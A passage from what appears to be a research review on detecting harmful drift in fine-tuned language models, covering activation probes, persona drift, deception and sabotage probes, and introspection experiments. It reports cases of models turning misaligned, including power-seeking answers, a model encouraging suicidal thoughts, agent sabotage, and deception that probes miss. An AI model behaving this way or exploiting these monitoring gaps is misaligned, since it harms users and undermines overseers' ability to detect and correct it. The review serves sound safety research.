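The filter is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Parekh removes the features that seem to reflect writing style. The method needs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and a clean fine-tuned model for comparison, but no examples labelled as harmful.

In the main experiment, Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into the training data of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. CANARY separated contaminated from clean models with an AUROC of 1.000 at every contamination level from 1% to 20%. A competing method, which amplifies the difference between the two models during text generation, produced no harmful answers until contamination reached 7.5%.

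In the dose series, the distance between contaminated and clean scores was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% harmful data and 3.67 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the detection limit assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share, which would have increased the distance about twentyfold unless the scores also became much more spread out. A score that barely changes with the dose may reflect some other difference between the contaminated and clean runs.

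The comparison with behaviour was also coarse. Parekh counted the competing method as detecting contamination if more than 5% of answers were harmful, which with 30 prompts meant at least two harmful answers. A model that gave harmful answers 3% of the time would produce fewer than two in 77% of such tests. Part of the apparent lead may therefore exist because the behavioural test was too small to detect the early change. In another experiment, which scored single prompts, the difference between the two models' output probabilities worked as well as CANARY (both had an AUROC of 0.96), and a linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 1.00.

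In the abstract, Parekh attributes the result at 1% to four model architectures, but the detailed results at that share come only from the small Qwen model. At 5%, the AUROC was about 0.82 on the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. On models that Parekh had fine-tuned with a very small LoRA, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86, which is a serious limitation because LoRA is widely used. Parekh also reports that training on harmless material or random tokens left no detectable signal. This is hard to reconcile with the large movements that Kaplan and Nghiem and colleagues found after harmless training, so the result needs independent replication.

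Another way to avoid labels is to take the directions from the weights. *Watch the Weights* subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which they differ most. It then checks whether a prompt's activations point along these directions. In models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches off safe behaviour, the method stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. It can reveal behaviour that fine-tuning has added, but a lost ability may be harder to detect because the loss need not produce unusual activations.

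### Drift within a conversation

Drift within a conversation has to be measured against the start of that conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how closely the model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. They studied three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model played 275 characters, such as a jester, a ghost or a consultant, and gave 1,200 answers per character. The team discarded answers that didn't fit the character and averaged the activations over the rest.

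If **m**_A is the average activation in the model's normal role and **m**ₖ is the average for character *k*, the Assistant Axis is

**a** = **m**_A − (1/*K*) Σ **m**ₖ,

where *K* is the number of characters that the model fully played. The team also looked for the direction along which the characters differ most from each other, without using the model's normal role. It was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Closeness to the assistant role therefore seems to be a major way in which the models distinguish characters.

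The researchers then tracked the average reading across turns. Programming and other well-defined tasks kept the models near their normal position. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users moved the models away from it, and so did pressing the models to reflect on their own workings. This difference between subjects suggests that text length isn't the only cause of the shift. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B gradually moved away from the assistant role and eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

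Interventions support the interpretation of the axis. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to identify as someone else. Restricting activations to their usual range along the axis reduced harmful or bizarre responses without making the models less capable. However, a model playing a pirate at a user's request would also move away from the assistant end, so the movement alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

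This method detects a temporary change in the model's state, whereas the methods that compare a fine-tuned model with a reference detect lasting changes.

### Competence in damaged models

There is much less evidence about lost competence. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a probe as a quick substitute for the benchmark tests that developers run during training. The probe takes the model's activations for a question, before the model has written anything, and predicts the chance of a correct answer. To get target values for training the probe, the researchers had the model answer each question several times and counted the correct answers. For the base version of OLMo 3 7B, the probe reduced the time for one evaluation from about 47 minutes to 3.

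The team also damaged one checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 times the weights' typical size. Because the noise is a lasting change, this directly tests whether degradation can be detected. The scores are averages over questions from six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Version | Actual score | Predicted score | AUROC of the probe |
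|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| Noise of 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

The predictions fell when the actual scores fell, but by less than a third as much. With the weaker noise, the actual score dropped by 0.039 and the prediction by 0.012. With the stronger noise, the drops were 0.205 and 0.060. The prediction for the model with weaker noise was higher than the undamaged model's actual score, so an engineer would have noticed the decline only by comparing predictions.

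The drop of 0.012 may not be distinguishable from noise. The team made one damaged version at each level and gave no noise floor for the predicted average. Repeating the test with different random noise of the same strength would show how much the predictions vary.

The AUROC hardly changed, although the more heavily damaged model had lost about 40% of its score. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the questions for a given version of the model, and that ranking can stay the same if every question becomes harder. A probe could also do well by recognising which questions are difficult for most models, and adding noise to the weights doesn't change the questions. This may be why the AUROC fell so little, but the team didn't test this explanation by comparing the probe with a text-only classifier.

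The successful probe was nonlinear, probably the design that Liu and colleagues call Submodel, a small transformer that receives activations from many layers. They don't name the probe used in the damage test, but its AUROC on the undamaged checkpoint is the same as Submodel's. Their linear probe averaged only 0.581 on that checkpoint, compared with 0.580 for a prediction based on the model's loss. On the two mathematics benchmarks, the linear probe scored 0.504 and 0.471, no better than guessing. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a linear probe can measure lost competence.

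### Errors by an unchanged model

A probe can also predict individual errors by a model whose weights never change. Its success then shows that it can detect inputs or situations the model handles badly, not that the model has become worse.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. On five simulated tasks, covering part of the image with a black rectangle lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

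Within failed attempts, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972, whereas a measure of how much the robot's actions varied under small image changes scored 0.496. The probe's average precision was only 0.352. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged as the threshold becomes less strict, and random guessing scores about the share of cases that are positive. It can be low even when AUROC is high because the steps just before a failure are rare, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms for each correct one.

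The probe also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt when the camera image was normal. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold on those same attempts, so the average may be higher on new ones. The training and test attempts shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the researchers applied the probe to attempts with a shaking camera image, its AUROC fell to 0.689. They point out that the probe might be responding to poor image quality or to how far the task had progressed.

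For language models, the obvious alternative to such a probe is the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it gives to its preferred next token. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested whether activations reveal errors that this probability doesn't. He measured each error by the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. He then removed the parts of the probe's score and the loss that could be predicted from confidence and the length of the activation vector, and calculated the correlation between what remained of each.

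Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60% of the original correlation. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Fitting alone does not explain what remained, because a GPT-2 probe trained on shuffled labels reached only 0.014. On question-answering tasks, a probe trained on ordinary text caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring missed when 20% of answers were flagged. The benefit is hard to judge from this figure, since flagging 20% of answers at random would catch about 20% of any group of errors.

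Some models had almost no signal left. Carmichael treats a correlation of 0.15 or less as too weak to count as a signal. Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.286, but Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.091 and 0.093. In Pythia, a family of models trained in nearly the same way at different sizes, the correlation was about 0.10 in all three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads and at least 0.21 in the other six. More complex probes didn't restore the signal in the models where he tested them. Only one combination of layers and heads fell below the threshold in Pythia, so the experiment can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count.

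Carmichael also used Pythia's saved checkpoints to follow the signal during training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.297 early on, rose to 0.314, and ended at 0.106. He fitted new probes at each checkpoint, so outdated probes can't explain the drop. The model kept getting better at predicting text over the same period, so it would have been wrong to take the probe's falling accuracy as a sign of degradation.

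## Comparing the internal reading with behaviour

In Pythia, a probe became less accurate while the model improved, so a probe reading means little without a comparison to the model's behaviour. For any update, researchers can check whether the reading moved by more than its noise floor and whether behaviour changed by more than chance would explain, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Behaviour unchanged | Behaviour changed |
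|---|---|---|
| Reading unmoved | Qwen after training on 7.5% harmful advice | Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests |
| Reading moved | Qwen after 75% harmful advice, with reasoning on | Llama after 75% harmful advice |

Three of the cases come from Kaplan's experiments with medical advice. When 7.5% of the training advice was harmful, Qwen's power-seeking reading differed from that of the version trained only on correct advice by no more than 1% of its full shift, and the model's answers about self-interest hadn't changed. This agreement is weak evidence that nothing happened, because readings from two training runs on the same data can differ by 16% of the full shift. When 75% of the advice was harmful, Llama's reading moved by 94% of its full shift, and the model gave self-interested answers more often.

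### Harmfulness readings without refusals

The models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests still represented those requests as harmful. A harmfulness probe that still works after an update is therefore not evidence that the model still refuses such requests. Because the probe classifies requests rather than answers, its AUROC could stay at 0.95 while the refusal rate fell from 95% to 10%, and only testing the model's answers would reveal the fall. The probe would still be useful for filtering requests, perhaps most of all when the model no longer refuses harmful ones.

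The same thing can happen with honesty. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two misbehaving models, a "liar" and a "fanatic". Its probes detected the liar in 96% to 100% of cases but missed the fanatic. The probes measure whether a model represents itself as honest, so they can miss a model that does harm without any internal sign of dishonesty.

### Kaplan's dose experiment

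Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, whereas Llama 3.1 8B answers directly. Kaplan fine-tuned both on the mixtures of correct and harmful medical advice, then tested whether they had become more self-interested. The test has 30 questions, each worded six ways, about chances to gain resources, access or influence that a task doesn't require. Another language model classified the replies, and only those that declined the offer counted as aligned. Drift is the percentage-point change in the share of aligned replies relative to the version trained only on correct advice.

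The table shows the results for Qwen. The reading is a percentage of the full shift, and the last two columns give the share of harmful answers to medical questions that weren't in the training data.

| Harmful share of training data | Power-seeking reading | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on |
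|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 | 51% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | 54% | 7% |

At 75% harmful data, the drift was about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off, although the weights were identical. The 95% interval for the drift with reasoning on is −3.2 to +1.4, which includes zero, so a test with reasoning on would have passed this model.

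Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, so they match the model's behaviour in that condition. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking reading and the reasoning-off drift had both reached 71% of their full values. The match was looser at 50% harmful data, where the reading had reached 49% and the drift 35%. The conflict in the table is therefore between readings taken with reasoning off and answers given with reasoning on. Kaplan took no reading after the model had reasoned, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning moves the activations back or leaves the shift in place but stops it from affecting the answer.

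In Llama, the reading and the behaviour moved in the same direction. At 75% harmful data, the reading had reached 94% of its full shift, but self-interest drift had reached only 61% (18.6 points, compared with 30.6 at 100%). Kaplan nevertheless describes both as near their full shift at 75%. A second training run at 100% gave a drift of 25.3 points, which would make the behavioural figure 74%.

A little reasoning was enough to hide most of Qwen's drift. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, drift at 75% harmful data fell from 21 points to 5. Filler text in place of the reasoning had a smaller effect:

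| Before the answer | Drift at 75% harmful data | Drift at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −22.9 | −38.5 |
| 256 tokens of repeated dots | −14.9 | −30.8 |
| 256 tokens of one repeated sentence | −14.7 | −27.8 |
| 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning | −4.7 | −17.5 |

The filler seems to have removed about 45% as much drift as real reasoning did at the 75% dose. But the 95% interval for the difference between filler and no reasoning excluded zero in only one of four comparisons, and Kaplan chose these comparisons after seeing the data. An earlier attempt with meaningful filler failed because the model responded to the filler. After a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, most answers were about the trip.

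These runs also show how uncertain the 30-point figure is. Three measurements of the same fine-tuned model with reasoning off gave drifts of 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points. All three are far larger than the drift with reasoning on, but the true gap may be closer to 20 points than 30.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which may all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effects of the original safety training. Finally, reasoning makes every version of the model more aligned, so the versions have less room to differ.

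The low starting rate with reasoning on can't explain most of the gap. With reasoning off, the 75% dose raised the share of misaligned replies from 12.2% to 42.6%, multiplying the odds by about 5.3. With reasoning on, the version trained on correct advice gave misaligned replies 3.4% of the time. The same increase in odds would raise that to about 16%, a drift of 12 percentage points, but the measured drift was 1.2 points.

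The model doesn't seem to have reached a selfish conclusion in its reasoning and then concealed it. At the 75% dose, misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies. This check is rough, since Kaplan validated the classifier on answers, not reasoning.

Kaplan studied two small models and used one training run for most doses. With reasoning on, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. This may have hidden some drift, because the longest reasoning seemed to contain more of it. The questions also looked like tests, although the models didn't drift more on the most test-like ones. Kaplan did not test a model that deliberately hides its drift.

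A reading can also shift alongside a change in a behaviour other than the one it is named for. Training on correct advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading without making its answers more self-interested. But with reasoning off, the trained model's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the original's, and Llama's fell by 19 points after the same training. A finding that behaviour didn't change therefore applies only to the behaviours tested. These refusal results are exploratory and come from only 35 requests.

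### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

Readings agree with behaviour much better when researchers train the probe on the behaviour itself. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) recorded activations from Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then let the model reason and answer, and trained linear probes to predict its final answer from those activations.

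The researchers used 27 datasets, covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxic comments and fact checking. The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold; otherwise the model reasons as usual. They set the threshold at the lowest confidence above which at least 90% of predictions on validation data matched the model's eventual answer. Using the probe's predictions in this way cut computation by an average of 65%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points on any dataset.

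The method also predicted other behaviour. In the table, coverage is the share of prompts for which the probe was confident enough to predict, and consistency is how often those predictions were right.

| Behaviour | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Declining unanswerable questions, KnownUnknown | over 15% | over 90% |
| Declining unanswerable questions, SelfAware | over 44% | over 90% |
| Refusing malicious requests, WildJailbreak | over 83% | over 90% |
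| Failing to produce a required JSON format | over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | at least 84% |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | typically about 4% | high |

The low coverage matters for safety because a probe that is right 90% of the time on 15% of prompts provides no information about the other 85%. The 90% accuracy isn't guaranteed either. Ashok and May cite conformal prediction, a method with a proven bound on errors, but their threshold only requires 90% accuracy among the confident predictions on one validation set. On the JSON task, consistency fell as low as 84%.

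A further limitation of the result for malicious requests is that the researchers had told the model to refuse them, so a probe could predict many refusals by recognising malicious wording. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier would show how much the activations add.

The probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Ashok and May suggest that the activations can't reveal an error that the model lacks the knowledge to recognise. This seriously limits the use of probes for detecting lost competence, since a model that has forgotten a fact may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong. The probes also did slightly worse on prompts that led to longer answers.

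Probes can keep reading the activations as the model writes. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) used them to predict when a model would start repeating itself and continue until it ran out of tokens. They set thresholds to allow false alarms on 5% of normal responses. When the probes flagged a looping response in Llama or Apertus, another 8-billion-parameter model, the first alarm usually came before the loop began, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. In Mistral, most first alarms came after the loop had begun.

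AUROC didn't show this difference in timing. On Apertus, it was above 0.96 at every layer, even though the best layer flagged seven times as much of the text just before the loop as the worst layer did. A rule that flags any response reaching the length limit also had an almost perfect AUROC, but it could never give advance warning. A probe's readings may therefore match behaviour only because the behaviour has already begun.

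### Deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried several ways to build a probe for deception. One probe compared activations for the same true statements after instructions to be honest and after instructions to be dishonest. Another was trained on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. A third used only the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

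In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these probes in Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on role-play. Models answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt | False answer obeys a format instruction |
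|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first test, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When true and false answers both followed the character prompt, this cue was gone, and the instruction-based probe fell below chance.

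The last column tests whether a probe detects obedience instead of honesty. The model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and it can answer "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. An AUROC of 0.170 means the instruction-based probe ranked the false but obedient answer as more honest in about 83% of pairs. The probe had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in its training data.

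The new probe avoids this problem because its training data includes prompts that tell the model to answer wrongly. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues chose the training data to remove that cue. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, although each conversation had only one turn.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the instruction-based and role-play probes on statements that they considered honest. These included sarcasm, wrong answers given as part of a game, translations of someone else's lie, and lines spoken as characters such as an alien or a medieval peasant. The probes often flagged these statements as deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a baseline deception probe flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer about Boeing's 737 MAX.

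The two stress tests label falsehoods told in character in conflicting ways, so no probe could match both. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's falsehood as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, whereas Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's as honest because the character knows no better. The first approach is useful because either falsehood may mislead a user, and the second because only some falsehoods suggest an intention to deceive. Researchers have to decide which falsehoods count as deception before they compare a probe's reading with behaviour.

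Labels based on instructions add another difficulty. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank a model's actual lies in a game. The probes could tell the instructions apart even when the inserted response made no claim that could be true or false.

Recent results for AI agents are mixed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a falsification probe. The probe caught 56.8% of positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. It read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of a Gemini agent's work, so the results are not direct evidence about Gemini's activations.

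*Telling FIBS* (2026) gives stronger evidence that internal readings agree with behaviour. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its best probes flagged more of the steps after an agent had begun sabotage than either the agents' own reports or a text monitor, a separate language model that reads the text. On the largest Qwen model, they led the text monitor by 25 to 28 percentage points. The probes' lead was less consistent when measured by AUROC, and they beat the text monitors on only two of the three largest models.

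### Why readings and behaviour come apart

Part of the gap comes from chance. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose the model would refuse half of the prompts 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A probe that recovered these probabilities perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.80 for predicting individual refusals. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that it will refuse in all of ten attempts.

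The relation between reading and behaviour may also be far from linear. If the chance of refusal is σ(*s*), lowering *s* from 5 to 4 reduces refusals only from 99.3% to 98.2%, but lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces them from 73% to 50%. An early drop in the reading could therefore have no visible effect on the answers, while a later drop of the same size could have a large one.

Computation after the probed layer can also change the model's behaviour. In the earlier refusal formula, a model stopped refusing although its harmfulness reading didn't change. Written reasoning adds much more computation, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. A reading taken at the end of the prompt can't include what the model computes over the next thousand tokens.

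Context changes behaviour without changing the weights. A system prompt can make a model answer as an assistant or as a flat-earther, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A reading from one kind of conversation is therefore a poor guide to other kinds. Some contexts have less effect than expected. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation, the original Qwen gave no harmful medical answers, but it left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning.

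Several mechanisms can also lead to the same act. Gupta and colleagues list confusion about instructions, role-play, habits rewarded in training (such as always finishing a task), and a genuine internal goal. A model that ignores a shutdown command might do so for any of these reasons, and a probe for one of them would miss the others. Misaligned answers can also arise without harmful training data. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned.

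Sometimes the behavioural measurement is wrong. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. If an internal reading changes but the measured behaviour doesn't, the behavioural test may be too insensitive or use an unsuitable judge.

### Evidence for a behavioural claim

Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's behaviour, about the consequences of that behaviour, and about its causes. The direct evidence that an update has made a model refuse less often comes from comparing its answers before and after the update, under the same conditions and with enough repetitions to measure the noise. An internal reading can replace this test only if researchers have already shown that it predicts the behaviour.

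Comparing the internal reading with behaviour requires several updated versions of the same model with measured refusal rates, including some that refuse less and some that went through harmless training. Researchers would fit the relation between reading and refusals on some of these versions, fix the alarm threshold, and test it on kinds of update they had left out. Nghiem and colleagues tested their trait monitor in nearly this way, and it failed badly when the calibration data left out similar harmful training. Researchers must also take the reading under the conditions in which people will use the model. For a model that reasons, this means testing with reasoning on and off, because operators often shorten or disable it to save money.

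The number of updates limits what such a test can establish. If a reading were correct on all of 20 independent updates, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, since a reading with that error rate would get all 20 right about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Showing causation also requires an intervention. If movement along the power-seeking direction made Qwen more self-interested, moving the activations back should reduce its self-interested answers, while moving them equally far in random directions should not. In Kaplan's experiment, the reading and the behaviour both rise with the dose, but the experiment doesn't include this intervention, so harmful training may have caused the two changes separately.

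Gupta and colleagues accept that evidence of a behaviour can justify monitoring and further investigation before anyone knows its cause. Similarly, a change in the internal reading is a good reason to run behavioural tests sooner, even if it can't be used to predict their results. Skipping the tests just because the reading hasn't changed would be risky, since the models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned would have passed a check based on the reading alone.

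## Asking the model whether it has changed

A user who suspects that a model has become worse can ask it whether it has changed. This requires no probe or earlier test results, but a fluent answer may not reflect the model's internal state. Researchers therefore alter a model's activations and check whether its report changes to match. Most of these experiments use brief alterations, and only a few test whether a model can report lasting changes such as quantization or fine-tuning.

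### When a report counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The first is that the model's description of its internal state must be accurate. The second is that the description must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so meets the first criterion but not the second.

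The causal influence must also run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Suppose a model gets three sums wrong and then reports that something is the matter with it. The report is true and may be useful, but anyone reading the conversation could have inferred the same thing, so it adds little to an ordinary test of the model's answers.

Finally, the model must represent the fact about its state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a model's representation of love and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that word has become likely. Lindsey doesn't test this criterion directly, but asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. An impulse to say "love" wouldn't by itself produce a "yes" to that question.

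### Injected concepts

Lindsey asked the model to talk about each of 50 words, recorded the activation just before each answer, and subtracted the average for other words. The resulting vector represents the concept. To test the model, Lindsey told it that researchers could inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey added a concept vector to the residual stream while the model processed the question and wrote its answer, as in steering.

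A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3%.

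The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones could make it produce rambling text about the concept without detecting anything unusual. It detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were much longer than the concept vectors that worked best.

The model's answers also depended on whether the experiment was explained to it. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 responses suggested any awareness of the concept. Asking a deployed model whether it has got worse is closer to asking this question without an explanation than with one.

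A model's ability to detect an injection seems to depend on the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the model began to tell the two cases apart only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The study also found that a model's tendency to refuse suppresses some correct detections.

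### The bias towards "yes"

An injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that this explained all of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent detection of injections. They compared the logits for "YES" and "NO", the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. When they asked about an injected thought, "YES" scored 3.96 lower than "NO" without an injection. Their strongest injection in the first layer raised "YES" by 3.19 relative to "NO". The same injection raised it by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

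Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. Before this comparison, detection accuracy had seemed to reach 97.3% because the team had adjusted for the model's usual preference for "NO". Without that adjustment, the model still favoured "NO" on average, by 3.96 − 3.19 = 0.77.

Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Both results may be right, since Opus 4.1 is a far more capable model.

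Unrelated questions are a fairly easy control, because a bias might appear only when the question resembles the one about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, therefore asked Qwen3-235B more similar questions: whether another model had received an injected thought, whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the model said "yes" about another model as often as about itself.

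Even at one of the more favourable settings, the model reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed about the cow in 16%. At the layers where it said "yes" much less often about another model, it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims. The model therefore does detect some injections, but fewer than the raw rate suggests.

Asking the model to choose between sentences removes the problem, because a general push towards "yes" doesn't favour any of them. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Both results held only for injections in the early layers. The model apparently had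 usable information about the injection, although its "YES" or "NO" answer didn't reflect it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also gives evidence against the explanation that injected vectors trigger detection simply by biasing the model towards "yes". If a vector triggers detection only because it points towards "yes", the opposite vector should point away from "yes" and not trigger detection. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between each pair's vectors in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection.

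### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lindsey's definition of success requires the model to detect an injection and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these are separate abilities and that only detection is introspective. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and examined the wrong answers. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had a vague sense of the content, their wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept.

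In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the model's earlier acknowledgement, "Ok.", with the injected word, such as "Bread.", so that the model appeared to have said it. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6% to 24%. The largest gain in detection at any layer was 11 percentage points. With no injection, the inserted word never led either model to claim that it had detected one.

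Their explanation is that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. Correct guesses come from the steering itself, which makes the injected word more likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection and identification to largely different layers, which supports treating them as separate. If degradation produced the same kind of signal, a model might usefully report that something was wrong, but its description of the problem would be mostly made up.

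### Internal signals stronger than the answer

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test of whether the report comes from inside the model. Transformers store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The team steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange with a fixed text, then switched the steering off and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The model had produced no odd output from which to infer the injection, so it could rely only on traces in the stored results.

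When the team asked a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The team also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to show which words they would make most likely. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, but it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. When the team added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, more of this signal reached the final answer, and the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without.

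The control questions only partly support the team's interpretation. Injection changed the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it changed the answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts, these answers changed more than the answer about injection did. Injection may therefore have a larger effect wherever the model is unsure.

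Accuracy also varied erratically with the prompt. Qwen was most accurate (84%) when meaningless filler text preceded a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. The explanatory document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model choose the injected concept from a list of nine. They measured the mutual information between the injected concepts and the model's choices, which is zero if the two are unrelated and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if every choice is right. The figure read from the later layers was 0.61 bits with the plain question and 1.05 bits with the document. Under the most favourable prompt, the model nearly always recognised "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". The team regards this as evidence that the internal signal has content. Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment doesn't separate recognising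 a concept from merely becoming more likely to say its name.

### Noise and dropout

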